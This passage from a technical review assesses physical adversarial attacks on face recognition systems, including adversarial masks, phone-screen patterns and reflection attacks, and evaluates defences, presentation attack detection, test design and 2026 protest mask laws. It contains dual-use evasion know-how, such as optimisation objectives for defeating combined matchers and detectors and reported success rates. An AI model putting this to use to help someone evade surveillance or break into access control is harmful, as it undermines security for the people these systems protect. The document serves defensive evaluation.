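Companies rarely disclose which recognition model their product uses, so a pattern designed on other models has to transfer to the undisclosed one. Wei and colleagues describe this as a central challenge for adversarial patches and stickers. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can also make only a limited number of queries to a real camera.

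An iPhone allows only five failed matches, which rules out some methods that work in a laboratory. The forehead patch described earlier, for example, took thousands of queries to design.

Most cameras record many frames of each person. This makes evasion harder, because the wearer must go unrecognised in every frame, but it can make impersonation easier. If a pattern matches the target in 5% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one match in ten frames is about 40%. A system that requires several matches within a short period removes most of this advantage.

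Some systems use infrared and depth sensing alongside ordinary colour images. A pattern designed in visible colours may lose its contrast in infrared, because inks of different colours can reflect similar amounts of infrared light. Depth sensing is probably less of an obstacle, since a thin pattern follows the shape of the face beneath it. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why their adversarial glasses, which hardly change the depth of the face, pass a commercial liveness service more consistently.

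Staff can also notice things that the software misses. For example, a guard may stop someone who is wearing a strange mask or holding a phone in front of their mouth.

### How presentation attack detection works

Some presentation attack detection (PAD) systems ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head. Others analyse the image for signs of a fake, such as printed paper's texture or a screen's pixel pattern, or for signs of life, such as the slight colour changes a pulse causes in skin.

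The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for PAD:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system classifies as attacks.

A stricter threshold lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER. The standard also includes a measure of how often the matcher accepts attack presentations as the target. Impersonators and evaders must both pass the PAD check, but an impersonator must also match the target, while an evader must avoid matching their own entry.

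An APCER applies only to the kinds of attack tested. If a system misses 2 of 100 printed photographs and 90 of 100 adversarial masks, its APCER is 2% for photographs and 90% for masks. A buyer who sees only the first figure might think the system is secure against both.

PAD developers have mostly worked on detecting replicas, such as printed photographs, screen replays and silicone masks, which show the camera a copy of another person's face. An adversarial accessory leaves much of the wearer's face visible, including real skin around the eyes, and the wearer has a pulse and can blink and turn their head when asked. A PAD model trained on replicas therefore receives strong evidence of a live person, and only the accessory itself might reveal the attack.

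### Early tests on masked faces

Using 13,113 videos, Fang and colleagues found in 2021 that PAD methods trained on bare faces rejected many genuine people in masks.

The table gives results for four of the seven methods, each trained once on bare faces only and once on data that included masked faces and all the attack types. "Attacks missed" refers to printed photographs with a real mask on top. Fang and colleagues set each threshold so that the method rejected 10% of genuine videos in a separate development set.

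| Method | Masked people rejected, bare-face training | Attacks missed, bare-face training | Masked people rejected, mixed training | Attacks missed, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and colour features | 4% | 72% | 11% | 37% |
| Inception-v3, fine-tuned | 84% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
| Inception-v3, trained from scratch | 48% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| DeepPixBis | 29% | 6% | 25% | 2% |

The texture method seemed to work well for genuine users in masks, but it let through nearly three quarters of the attacks. The fine-tuned Inception-v3 network missed few attacks, partly because it rejected almost everyone in a mask. Training it on masked faces corrected this, but it then missed four times as many attacks.

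Errors were even larger when the methods were trained on one collection and tested on another. Fang and colleagues also trained the methods on Oulu-NPU, a public collection of bare-faced videos. The methods then rejected 2% to 17% of genuine videos from Oulu-NPU, but 40% to 80% of genuine bare-faced videos from the new collection and 68% to 100% of genuine masked ones. A PAD model can therefore reject many genuine users when it is deployed at a new site.

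The study also tested ArcFace with people enrolled wearing masks and the threshold reset to suit. The system then accepted 94% of fakes showing the person in a mask, up from 89% when people enrolled with bare faces. It accepted 71% of fakes showing the person's bare face, down from 99%.

Nobody in the study wore an adversarial mask. A person wearing one would look more like the study's genuine masked users than like its photographs and screens. A PAD model trained on bare faces might reject that person, but it would reject many people in plain masks too. To find out whether PAD detects the adversarial pattern, researchers would have to test the same people in both adversarial and plain masks.

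### Nylon masks that copy a face

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* tested presentation attack detection (PAD) on printed fabric masks that people wore. The researchers bought 28 stretchable masks from an Etsy seller. The 25 participants wore them on the front and back of the head, and the team also put them on three mannequins. For comparison, 100 people recorded videos of their own faces.

The team filmed everything indoors over three months with an iPhone 11 Pro and extracted 3,760 genuine images and 51,218 attack images. They used the phone only as a camera, so the study did not test Face ID.

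Five existing PAD methods, none trained on nylon masks, then classified the images. The researchers tested four versions of each method, trained on different combinations of public datasets, and averaged the results. The table gives the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the APCER and BPCER are equal. It also shows how many genuine faces each method rejected at a threshold that let 5% of the worn masks through.

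| Method | Equal error rate, worn on the face | Genuine faces rejected if 5% of worn masks pass | Equal error rate, mannequin's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 16.5% | 12.5% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% |

The best methods detected nylon masks fairly well, although they hadn't been trained on any. The researchers suggest that the stretched fabric blurs the printed face and removes fine texture in a consistent way, which a PAD model can detect. GACD's results depended heavily on its training data. The standard deviation across its four versions was 21 percentage points, larger than its average error rate.

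These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the threshold for each was chosen using the nylon masks. An operator has to set the threshold before knowing what attackers will bring, so the share of masks that pass could be much higher than 5%. The study also did not run a face matcher, so it does not show whether any wearer would have passed as the person printed on the mask.

A nylon mask covers the wearer's whole face with a printed image of someone else's. The results suggest that PAD could also detect traces of printing on an adversarial fabric mask. But a fabric mask leaves the eyes and forehead bare, so a method that averages evidence over the whole face might still classify the wearer as genuine.

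### A phone screen against a commercial camera

Leonenkova and colleagues tested a commercial face recognition camera from an unnamed maker. Volunteers held a smartphone near the mouth, displaying an adversarial pattern designed to stop the camera from recognising them. A screen avoids the colour errors of printing and can switch between patterns instantly.

The team optimised each pattern on three open recognition models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, using the ensemble approach described earlier. They made one version with a total variation (TV) penalty, which keeps a pattern smooth, and one without. They also used three older methods to make patterns for the same phone screen. Each of the five volunteers tried five patterns per method, five times each, for a total of 125 trials per method.

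| Method | Trials in which the camera did not name the right person | Average confidence that a face was present | Similarity on Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, with smoothing | 56% | 61.6 | 0.755 |
| New method, without smoothing | 48% | 62.6 | 0.777 |
| Zolfi and colleagues' method | 28% | 56.3 | 0.784 |
| FaceOff | 24% | 52.0 | 0.787 |
| Sibling-Attack | 24% | 43.9 | 0.804 |

The new patterns roughly doubled the success rate of the older ones. The camera's face-detection confidence was also higher with the new patterns, so they did not work simply by hiding the face from the detector. The camera still recognised the volunteers in 44% of trials with the best method.

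In tests by Leonenkova and colleagues, the smoothed pattern did better than the unsmoothed one on the camera, on the online service Face++ and on MobileFaceNet, a small open model. These results point against their argument that a pattern on a screen does not need smoothing, because nobody has to print it. A camera blurs fine detail whether the pattern is on paper or on a screen, which may explain the difference.

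The result for Zolfi and colleagues' method is consistent with the corridor test. A phone screen covers much less of the face than a fabric mask, and the corridor system used the same recogniser that the team had used to design the mask. The 28% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the fabric mask would work on this camera.

Each volunteer contributed a fifth of the trials, so one person who was hard for the camera to recognise could have changed the rates considerably. Leonenkova and colleagues note that the camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen, but they give no numbers for these controls. They also give no match threshold for Face++, so its similarity scores do not show whether any pattern would have prevented a match there.

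Like other evasion attacks, this one would be more useful for avoiding a watchlist camera than for opening a locked door, although staff could easily see a phone held up to the face. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test the manufacturer's defences, but they shared their findings with the company.

### Ghost Attack and its laptop faces

*Ghost Attack* tested the reflection attack described earlier on photographs rather than live people. A laptop displayed one person's photograph, a sheet of glass reflected a second person's face from a tablet, and a phone photographed the combination.

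The impersonation success rate was modest at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, although the paper describes it as high. The table gives the share of frames that each recogniser accepted as anyone other than the person on the laptop, and the share it accepted as the reflected person. The last column shows how many of the 100 videos had at least one accepted frame.

| Recogniser | Frames accepted as someone else | Frames accepted as the reflected person | Videos with an accepted frame |
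|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.04% | 0% | 2 |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19 |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22 |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 7.3% | 27 |
| ArcFace | 13.7% | 0% | 81 |

ArcFace looks the most vulnerable, but almost all its false matches were with a third person who appeared on neither screen. At a false match rate of 1%, some such matches would occur by chance in a collection of 100 people, and the paper does not give their rate without the reflection. The frames include weak reflections as well as strong ones, which lowers the rates for all five recognisers, so an attacker who could hold the best setting might do better.

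The PAD results are harder to interpret, because every face in the experiment was already on a screen. A PAD model that worked properly would have flagged all the images, with or without the reflection.

| PAD model | Passed as live, no reflection | Passed as live, strongest reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94% | 95% |
| DeepPixBis | 90% | 80% |
| DeepFace | 95% | 89% |

All three models accepted about nine in ten ordinary laptop images as live faces. The reflection made almost no difference to MobileNetV2 and made the other two models less likely to accept the images. The experiment therefore shows that these PAD models failed to detect a laptop screen, but gives little evidence that the reflection can get a live attacker past a working PAD system.

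The researchers argue that tests with people would not change their conclusions, because the recognisers and detectors handled the unaltered laptop images normally. That argument is reasonable for the matcher but not for presentation attack detection (PAD), which is meant to tell a living face from a picture on a screen.

The four morph detectors let through between 16% and 61% of the attack frames at a threshold that rejected 3% of genuine images. They had been trained on digital morphs, not on morphs made with light. The paper reports the matcher, PAD and morph results separately and does not give the share of frames that passed all three checks. With buffalo_l at an FMR of 1%, at most 7.3% of the frames passed the matcher, so the share that passed all three could not be higher.

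All the recognisers and detectors were research models or open software, and none of the equipment used structured light to measure depth, as some phones do.

### Other tests on commercial systems

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports much higher success rates for AdvColor, a physical attack designed to be easy to launch without access to the system's internals. AdvColor fooled an anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and the complete recognition pipeline 88% of the time. These rates show that anti-spoofing does not always stop a physical attack, but they are not a substitute for testing a printed mask.

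A survey in the same paper found that noticeable attacks that are easy to carry out threaten commercial systems more than imperceptible ones. The phone-screen attack and wearing an ordinary mask are both noticeable and easy to carry out.

Liu and colleagues report that their printed impersonation masks work against commercial recognition systems, even when the attacker has only a low-resolution photograph of the target. Their single physical example, described earlier, shows a higher similarity score. This is weaker evidence than a successful login, which requires the score to pass the product's threshold.

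Yang and colleagues tested 3D-printed adversarial glasses on five volunteers, each trying to match the same person from a public photograph collection. The volunteers reproduced the simulator's poses and lighting. The glasses made with the three-dimensional method did better than the comparison version, as the simulation had predicted. This supports using the simulator to compare designs, although one target and five wearers are too few to estimate a success rate for the public.

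Some physical attacks need no pattern. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used radio interference to distort a phone camera's picture. Their tests included a commercial matcher, but they too photographed faces shown on a laptop.

No published study appears to have tested an adversarial mask on a phone that uses infrared and depth sensing, or on a commercial access-control system with a mask detector.

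### From simulation to recorded incidents

Digital simulation provides the weakest evidence for a physical attack. Tests with wearers are stronger, tests on a commercial product are stronger still, and a recorded incident would show that someone had used the attack outside a laboratory. The table gives the strongest evidence so far for each of the main attacks.

| Attack | Strongest evidence | Result |
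|---|---|---|
| Phone-screen pattern that prevents recognition | Commercial product, five people | Camera failed to name the right person in 56% of trials |
| Mask that prevents recognition | 30 wearers, open model | System identified one person |
| Mask that makes the wearer match someone else | Ten wearers, open model | 85% of images matched the target |
| Nylon mask that copies a face | 25 wearers, PAD only | Equal error rates from 2% to 17% |
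| Ghost Attack | Faces on a laptop, open models | At most 7% of frames matched the reflected person at an FMR of 1% |
| Mask that fools a recogniser and a mask detector | Printed patterns that software placed on faces | Detector found 2 of 20 masks |

As of December 2026, no public record appears to document a crime involving an adversarial mask. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the police might never learn that a mask had worked against a watchlist camera, and investigators who found one might take it for an ordinary printed mask.

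Criminals also have simpler options. They can hide from a camera with a scarf and sunglasses, which need no computation and work on every model to some degree. Fraudsters can attack online identity checks by feeding a face-swapped video into the camera stream, which avoids the problems of printing and lighting.

### Where masks meet cameras in 2026

Protests are now one of the main places where masks and face recognition come into conflict. About 13 police forces in England and Wales use live facial recognition, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings*. Police Scotland is still considering whether to introduce it.

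In August 2026, David Kennedy of the Scottish Police Federation said there was "little point" in spending millions on face recognition if people could simply hide their faces. He called for a discussion about whether officers need stronger powers to make people uncover their faces. His argument is weaker for ordinary masks, because the best algorithms can verify most people wearing them. Searching a watchlist for a moving person in a balaclava is much harder.

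England and Wales have a new offence of concealing one's identity near some protests. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an officer of inspector rank or above can designate an area for up to 48 hours. The officer must reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, that it has involved or is likely to involve crime, and that the designation would help prevent or control offences. A person who hides their identity there faces up to a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. People who cover their faces for health, religious or work reasons are exempt.

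The offence took effect at the end of June, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026). AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reports that police have also banned masks at a planned anti-immigration rally and counter-demonstration in southern England.

Such a ban removes most of the benefit of fooling a mask detector, because officers on the street can see the mask themselves and the law covers any item that conceals identity, with or without an adversarial pattern. A mask printed with a convincing lower face might escape notice from a distance, but no study has tested this.

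In the United States, Modesto, California, has moved in the opposite direction. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Modesto Over Mask Ban* (2026) announced in November that the city had agreed to end its ban on face coverings at protests. The ACLU argues that anonymity protects demonstrators from retaliation, online exposure and government surveillance. The dispute involved five arrests and nearly $825,000 in legal costs, according to CBS News' *Modesto moves to repeal controversial protest mask ban after $825,000 legal battle* (2026). Where masks are legal, a protester can wear a plain one openly and has little reason to hide it from a detector, unless a mask alert leads to closer scrutiny.

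## Which defences help, and how much?

Mask substitution appears to be the only defence that researchers have tried on footage of people wearing adversarial masks. It restored recognition to about the level seen with ordinary masks. Researchers have tested most other defences only on image files, and several of those failed once the attacker took them into account.

### Covering the worn mask with a plain one

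Zolfi and colleagues propose using software to draw a standard blue mask over the worn one before the recogniser computes an embedding. This keeps the adversarial pattern from reaching the recogniser, although the nose and mouth stay hidden.

They first tried this on about 10,000 images of 100 people with the adversarial mask drawn on. Substitution raised the recognition rate from 0.4% to 65.5%. On the corridor footage, it raised the share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer from 5.72% to 57.3%. That is slightly higher than the 53.04% for people wearing real blue masks, perhaps because the stored embeddings included photographs with digital masks, which the drawn mask resembles. It is well below the 74.83% for bare faces.

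The software also has to know when to draw the mask. If it does so only after a mask detector raises a flag, the result depends on d, the share of adversarial masks that the detector finds:

recognition rate = 57.3% × d + 5.72% × (1 − d)

The recognition rate would be about 52% with a detector that finds 90% of the masks, but about 9% with one that finds only 7%, as in Zhu and colleagues' digital test. These estimates combine results for different masks and assume that detection and recognition are unrelated, but they show how fooling the detector can make a defence ineffective even if it works well by itself.

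An operator could avoid this problem by drawing a mask on every face, comparing both the original and the altered image, and using the higher score. Bare faces would keep their full-face score, and masked faces would benefit from the substitution. However, strangers would have two chances to match, so the false match rate (FMR) could double unless the operator raised the thresholds. Using the higher score is also the wrong choice against impersonation, because an adversarial mask may produce a high score on the original image. To defend against impersonation, the system should require both images to match, which would reject more genuine users.

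Zolfi and colleagues did not optimise a mask to defeat substitution. An attacker who expected this defence might extend the pattern beyond the area the drawn mask covers, or try to disturb the facial landmarks the software uses to position the drawn mask.

### Training the recogniser on adversarial patterns

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training images, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite them. The objective is:

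minimise over θ: E[ max over δ: L(x with δ, y; θ) ]

θ denotes the network's weights. The inner step finds the pattern δ that harms the current network most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

How much adversarial training helps depends on the patterns used in training. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) trained networks on faint changes across the whole image and then attacked them with adversarial glasses. Under strong attacks, accuracy fell below 40%, although the networks had only ten people to tell apart. The same paper introduced Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which trains networks on strong patterns confined to a rectangle. DOA searches for a harmful position for the rectangle and then optimises the colours inside it.

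DOA protects poorly against masks. Tong and colleagues used it to retrain their five networks that identify faces from a fixed list of people. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them. On the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but DOA protected it much less against glasses and stickers. Training on one shape of pattern therefore does not reliably protect a network against another.

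Adversarial training can also make ordinary recognition worse. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), whose team designed the RSTAM impersonation masks, tested defences on a network that had to recognise 100 people. The network recognised 80.1% of bare faces after training with DOA, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. With DOA, it recognised only 1.2% of faces with an adversarial pattern in the shape of a respirator mask. Kilany and Mahfouz add that adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and leaves networks open to other kinds of attack.

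Training on plain coverings takes less work, but it teaches a network to cope with hidden parts of the face rather than to resist adversarial patterns. Liu and colleagues trained one network on images with randomly shaped areas blanked out. When software blanked out the exact area of the respirator mask, this network recognised 87.5% of faces, compared with 62.0% for a network with ordinary training. When the adversarial pattern stayed in place, neither network recognised any.

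Zolfi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training recognisers on adversarial masks, both universal and made for a particular person. Training on masks should help more than training on DOA's rectangles, since masks match the shape of the attack. An attacker with access to the retrained network could still optimise a new mask against it.

### Training the mask detector on printed faces

The detector that Zhu and colleagues tested missed most face prints. The obvious response is to train detectors on these prints, but no published study appears to have done so and measured the improvement.

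The training images would be easy to make. Zhu and colleagues selected 3,136 computer-generated faces as templates for their masks, and Zolfi and colleagues note that their masking software could produce training data for detectors. The detector could also learn from colour differences between the mask and the skin and from breaks in texture, to which Zhu and colleagues attribute their detector's success in finding 28% of face prints.

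However, if the software that draws masks onto training images always leaves the same faint seam around them, a detector may learn to find the seam and miss printed masks that lack it. Developers would need photographs of worn masks to rule this out.

A retrained detector may also give more false alarms, since a printed chin differs only slightly from a real one. Suppose retraining increases the detection of faced masks from 28% to 90%, but also increases false alarms on bare faces from 0.3% to 2%. If a camera records 6,000 bare faces an hour, staff would receive 120 false alarms in that time instead of 18.

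Attackers can also retrain their attacks against a new defence. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023) describes a detector for adversarial hats and glasses, and an attack that targets both this detector and the recogniser. A retrained mask detector should also be tested against a joint attack like this. If a developer adds Zhu and colleagues' masks to the training set and then tests on more masks from the same software, the test measures only whether the detector learned that attack.

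### Finding and removing the pattern

Another group of defences looks for the adversarial pattern itself, whatever object carries it. *RADAP* uses a segmenter, a network that marks the pixels that belong to a suspicious patch. It then blanks those pixels and passes the rest of the image to a recogniser trained on partly blanked faces. Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter on adversarial patches of many random shapes, so that it would not depend on the outline of glasses or a mask.

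Because the segmenter can be fooled like any other network, Liu and colleagues added a step called split and fill, which divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, each cell has 196 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 of them (about 7%), the system blanks the whole cell. To keep any of the pattern in a cell, an attacker must hide nearly every pixel there from the segmenter.

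The table shows the share of faces the system recognised when the adversarial pattern was shaped like a respirator mask. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and optimised the pattern against it.

| Defence | Bare faces | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 88.6% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Smoothing of sharp detail | 87.6% | 13.4% | 0% |
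| Segment and Complete, an earlier segmenter | 93.0% | 79.2% | 69.8% |
| *RADAP* without split and fill | 94.0% | 87.5% | 4.6% |
| *RADAP* with split and fill | 94.0% | 83.6% | 81.8% |

Without its split-and-fill grid, *RADAP* looks like the best defence unless the attacker targets it. The grid makes *RADAP* about four percentage points worse against an attacker who ignores the defence, but 77 points better against one who targets it.

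These are the best results for any defence against mask-shaped patterns, but they come from image files and a fixed list of 100 people. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a real mask completely replaces the colours of the face. Liu and colleagues describe how their attack approximated the segmenter's yes-or-no decision, but not how it handled the grid. An attack that also modelled the grid might be more successful.

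On networks that compare embeddings, *RADAP* with split and fill accepted 67% to 93% of same-person pairs with the mask pattern, at an FMR of 0.1%. It accepted at least 98% of pairs without a pattern. The attacker in that test did not target the defence.

Other methods repaint the suspicious area instead of blanking it. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) uses an image generator to find a patch and fill in what it covered. With FaceNet, accuracy was 100% on unaltered faces, 81.1% under one patch attack and 60.7% under another. Repainting suits a small sticker on a cheek better than a mask, because the generator has no image of the wearer's mouth and has to make one up. That mouth could mislead the recogniser much as a printed one does.

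Masks printed with facial features may be especially hard for these methods to detect, because many of the methods look for unnatural texture. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) makes its patches from parts of natural images, including faces, and suggests that this may explain their success against existing defences. A segmenter may likewise miss a printed chin that has no adversarial noise.

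Large adversarial patterns are also harder to defend against. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested defences for systems that detect people, not faces. One defence, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network, helped against patches of the usual size but gave no significant benefit when the patches were 1.5 times as wide and the attacker targeted the defence. The team then printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimised against several defended detectors. In a physical test with two wearers, the clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of images and from each of nine defended detectors in more than 64%. A mask covers much of the face, as clothes cover much of the body, so defences that work against small stickers may not work against masks.

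*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that the shortage of patch datasets for comparing detection methods significantly limits the development of defences.

### Why certified defences struggle with masks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a given image. Unlike a test result, the proof covers patch attacks within that size that nobody has invented yet.

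PatchCleanser (2022) works with any image classifier. It makes copies of the image and blanks a window in each at a different position. The positions are fixed so that at least one window completely covers any patch of a given size. If the classifier's answers for the copies differ, the method blanks a second window in those with a minority answer and checks whether that answer holds. The method provably classifies an image correctly despite any such patch if the classifier is right for every possible pair of windows on the unattacked version.

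PatchCleanser relies on the model recognising a face when two windows cover parts of it. This is realistic for a small sticker, but for a mask, each window must be as large as the mask, and two such windows can hide almost the whole face. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser recognised 63.2% of faces with adversarial stickers, 5.2% with glasses and only 0.4% with the respirator-shaped pattern.

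Certified methods used to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. This seems a smaller problem now, since PatchCleanser still recognised 92.7% of bare faces. Newer work on certification includes *MRCert* (2026), which aims to certify images that may already contain a patch when a deployed system receives them, and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), which develops a mathematical method for verifying a network's resistance to patches.

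### Comparing the eye region every time

Certifying a defence is difficult because a patch could be anywhere in the image. If an operator cares only about masks, the pattern must lie below the eyes, so the defence needs to cover only one fixed region. The system can crop the lower face out of every image and compare only the periocular region. Two images that are identical above the crop line then give identical embeddings, even if they differ below it.

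The guarantee holds only if the lower face does not affect where the crop falls. Alignment software often uses the nose and mouth as well as the eyes, so a pattern on the mask might shift the crop. Aligning by the eyes alone reduces this risk, though the rest of the face may still affect the software that locates the eyes.

Always-on periocular matching does not need a mask detector, so it cannot fail because a detector missed a mask. However, it is less accurate on bare faces. The closest measurement of this loss comes from Liu and colleagues. With the mask area perfectly blanked, their best network's recognition rate fell from 94.1% to 87.5%, which roughly doubles the error rate. A network trained on the eye region might do better, and NIST's results suggest that the best commercial algorithms lose less accuracy.

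Operators can keep most of the accuracy on bare faces by using the periocular matcher alongside the full-face one. One hypothetical watchlist system uses the periocular matcher for images that the mask detector flags and the full-face matcher for all others. A second runs the periocular matcher on every image, adds the full-face matcher when there is no flag, and raises an alert if either finds a match.

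The mask detector flags 90% of plain masks, 10% of adversarial masks and no bare faces. The full-face matcher recognises 98% of bare faces, 70% of faces in plain masks and 10% of those in adversarial masks. The periocular matcher recognises 90% of faces in each group. Within each group, each matcher's recognition rate is the same for flagged and unflagged images.

| Worn by people on the watchlist | People | Recognised if the system trusts a missing flag | Recognised if it always checks the eyes |
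|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 686 | at least 686 |
| Plain mask | 200 | 176 | at least 180 |
| Adversarial faced mask | 100 | 18 | at least 90 |

The figures in the last column are minimums because a second matcher may recognise some people whom the better one misses. Nearly all the benefit is in recognising people who wear adversarial masks. The second system also produces more false alerts. If each matcher wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 passers-by, then 100,000 bare-faced strangers cause 100 false alerts in the first system and up to 200 in the second.

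At a locked door, the second system should require both matchers to agree when there is no flag. Suppose 100 impostors wear masks made to match an enrolled person, and the detector again flags 10 of them. The full-face matcher accepts 80% of the other 90, and the periocular matcher accepts 1% of impostors. The first system lets in about 72 impostors and the second at most one. But out of 1,000 genuine users with bare faces, the first system rejects 20 and the second rejects 100 to 120.

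An impostor in a plain mask can still trigger the mask detector and be checked only by the periocular (eye-region) matcher, so people should be asked to remove their masks at the door. Using periocular matching all the time prevents attacks that rely on a pattern on the mask, but it does not guarantee protection against patterns on glasses, in make-up or on the forehead.

### Depth, infrared and several views

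Wei and colleagues report that anti-spoofing checks can detect flat adversarial accessories, and that such accessories work less well on commercial systems. Extra sensors may be part of the reason. The fabric of a mask printed with lips and nostrils stretches smoothly over the real ones, so a depth sensor would record a smooth surface where the colour image shows a mouth. This mismatch would be strong evidence of a mask. The printed features may also fade in infrared.

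No published study appears to have tested this on faced masks. Depth sensing also works best at short range, which suits phones and gates better than a camera at the end of a corridor. Attackers could mould a mask into the shape of a face, and Wei and colleagues describe three-dimensional adversarial surfaces as a way to address the weaknesses of flat ones. Infrared is not a complete defence either. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* lists a 2018 attack, Invisible Mask, that uses infrared.

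A system can also gather more evidence with an ordinary camera. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to combine up to four views of a face and choose where the camera should turn next. They tested it on simulated faces, with 100 pairs of images for each attack goal and patches covering 8% of the image.

Attackers who targeted the defence succeeded in 22.1% of evasion attempts and 8.3% of impersonation attempts, compared with 100% of both against the undefended recogniser. Accuracy on ordinary faces rose from 88.9% to 90.5%. The attack used an approximate gradient because the exact one needed too much memory, so an attacker with more memory might succeed more often.

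Simply taking more pictures helped much less. When the camera moved at random and an ordinary recogniser combined the views, the Face3DAdv patterns described earlier still succeeded in 77% of impersonation attempts. These patterns were optimised for different head positions, so they kept working as the view changed.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the method to plan several camera movements ahead, again using simulated faces. Both versions need a camera that can turn, or an equivalent. A fixed camera in a corridor gets different views as a person walks past, but the system cannot control them. Neither version has been tested with worn masks.

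### Human review

Staff at a gate or door can defeat an adversarial mask completely by asking the wearer to remove it, but with a watchlist camera they usually have no reason to stop anyone unless the system raises an alert.

An inspector who examines only flagged faces will never examine a mask that the detector missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged faces would catch few mask wearers. If 6,000 people pass in an hour and staff check 2% of them at 12 seconds each, the checks take 24 minutes, and any one mask wearer has a 98% chance of avoiding them. Over several weeks, however, the sample would show how often the detector misses masks in use.

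Staff time is better spent on images where the periocular matcher finds a watchlist match and the full-face matcher does not, because something below the eyes may have changed the result. The system can send these images to staff even when the mask detector detects no mask. Reviewers should check the edge of the jaw and the ears for fabric as well as compare the faces, because people also make more errors when a mask covers part of a face.

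### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong when it is tested only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. Wu and colleagues tested PatchZero, which finds suspicious patches and blanks them. A standard attack designed to fool only the recogniser evaded recognition 6.9% of the time, but an attack designed to defeat PatchZero as well succeeded 88.9% of the time.

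One cause is that the earlier attack was not designed to evade the patch finder. Another is that some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as a yes-or-no decision about each pixel. The attacker's optimisation then has no information about which changes would help, so it stops even though a successful pattern exists. Attackers can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then test the finished pattern on the real system.

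For the same reason, a tester should attack the whole system and not each part in turn. To pass the second watchlist system unnoticed, someone must stay below the limits of both matchers and, if staff review mask flags, of the detector as well. A suitable objective is:

minimise over δ: E[ max( s_face − τ_face, s_eyes − τ_eyes, m − c ) ]

s_face and s_eyes are the similarity scores from the two matchers, and τ_face and τ_eyes are their thresholds. The detector's probability of a mask is m, and c is its cut-off. E averages over changes in pose, lighting and printing. The maximum selects the check closest to catching the wearer, so the optimisation cannot make up for failing one check by doing very well on another. In practice, the tester would rescale the three terms to make them comparable.

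A pattern on a mask cannot lower the periocular matcher's score, s_eyes, if the crop excludes the mask. When s_eyes is above its threshold, no mask pattern can bring the maximum in the objective below zero. The tester should therefore repeat the attack with glasses and a mask together.

### A minimal test

A useful test of a system with a mask detector needs at least five parts:

- **Unseen masks.** The set should include plain, patterned and faced masks, as well as adversarial masks optimised against the whole system. None of the designs, template faces or printing methods should appear in the detector's training data.
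- **Several detectors.** Testers should try each mask on at least three detectors with different designs and training data, and optimise it against only some of them. This shows whether a mask exploits a general weakness or a peculiarity of one model.
- **Real wearers.** The same people should walk past the camera with bare faces and in every type of mask, in different lighting and on more than one day. If none of 30 wearers evades the system, the true rate could still be almost 10%. With 100 wearers, the limit falls to about 3%.
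- **Both error rates.** For the detector, these are missed masks and false alarms. For each matcher, they are the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the FMR. Testers should fix every threshold in advance and count detection failures as errors.
- **Every branch.** Testers should measure what happens to flagged and unflagged images separately, including impostors who trigger the flag on purpose. They should also record how often the matcher and the detector fail on the same person, since the separate rates do not give this figure.

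A session with 30 people and five conditions (no mask, plain, patterned, face-printed and adversarial) requires 150 walks. The corridor test involved 210, so a university laboratory could run a test of this size.
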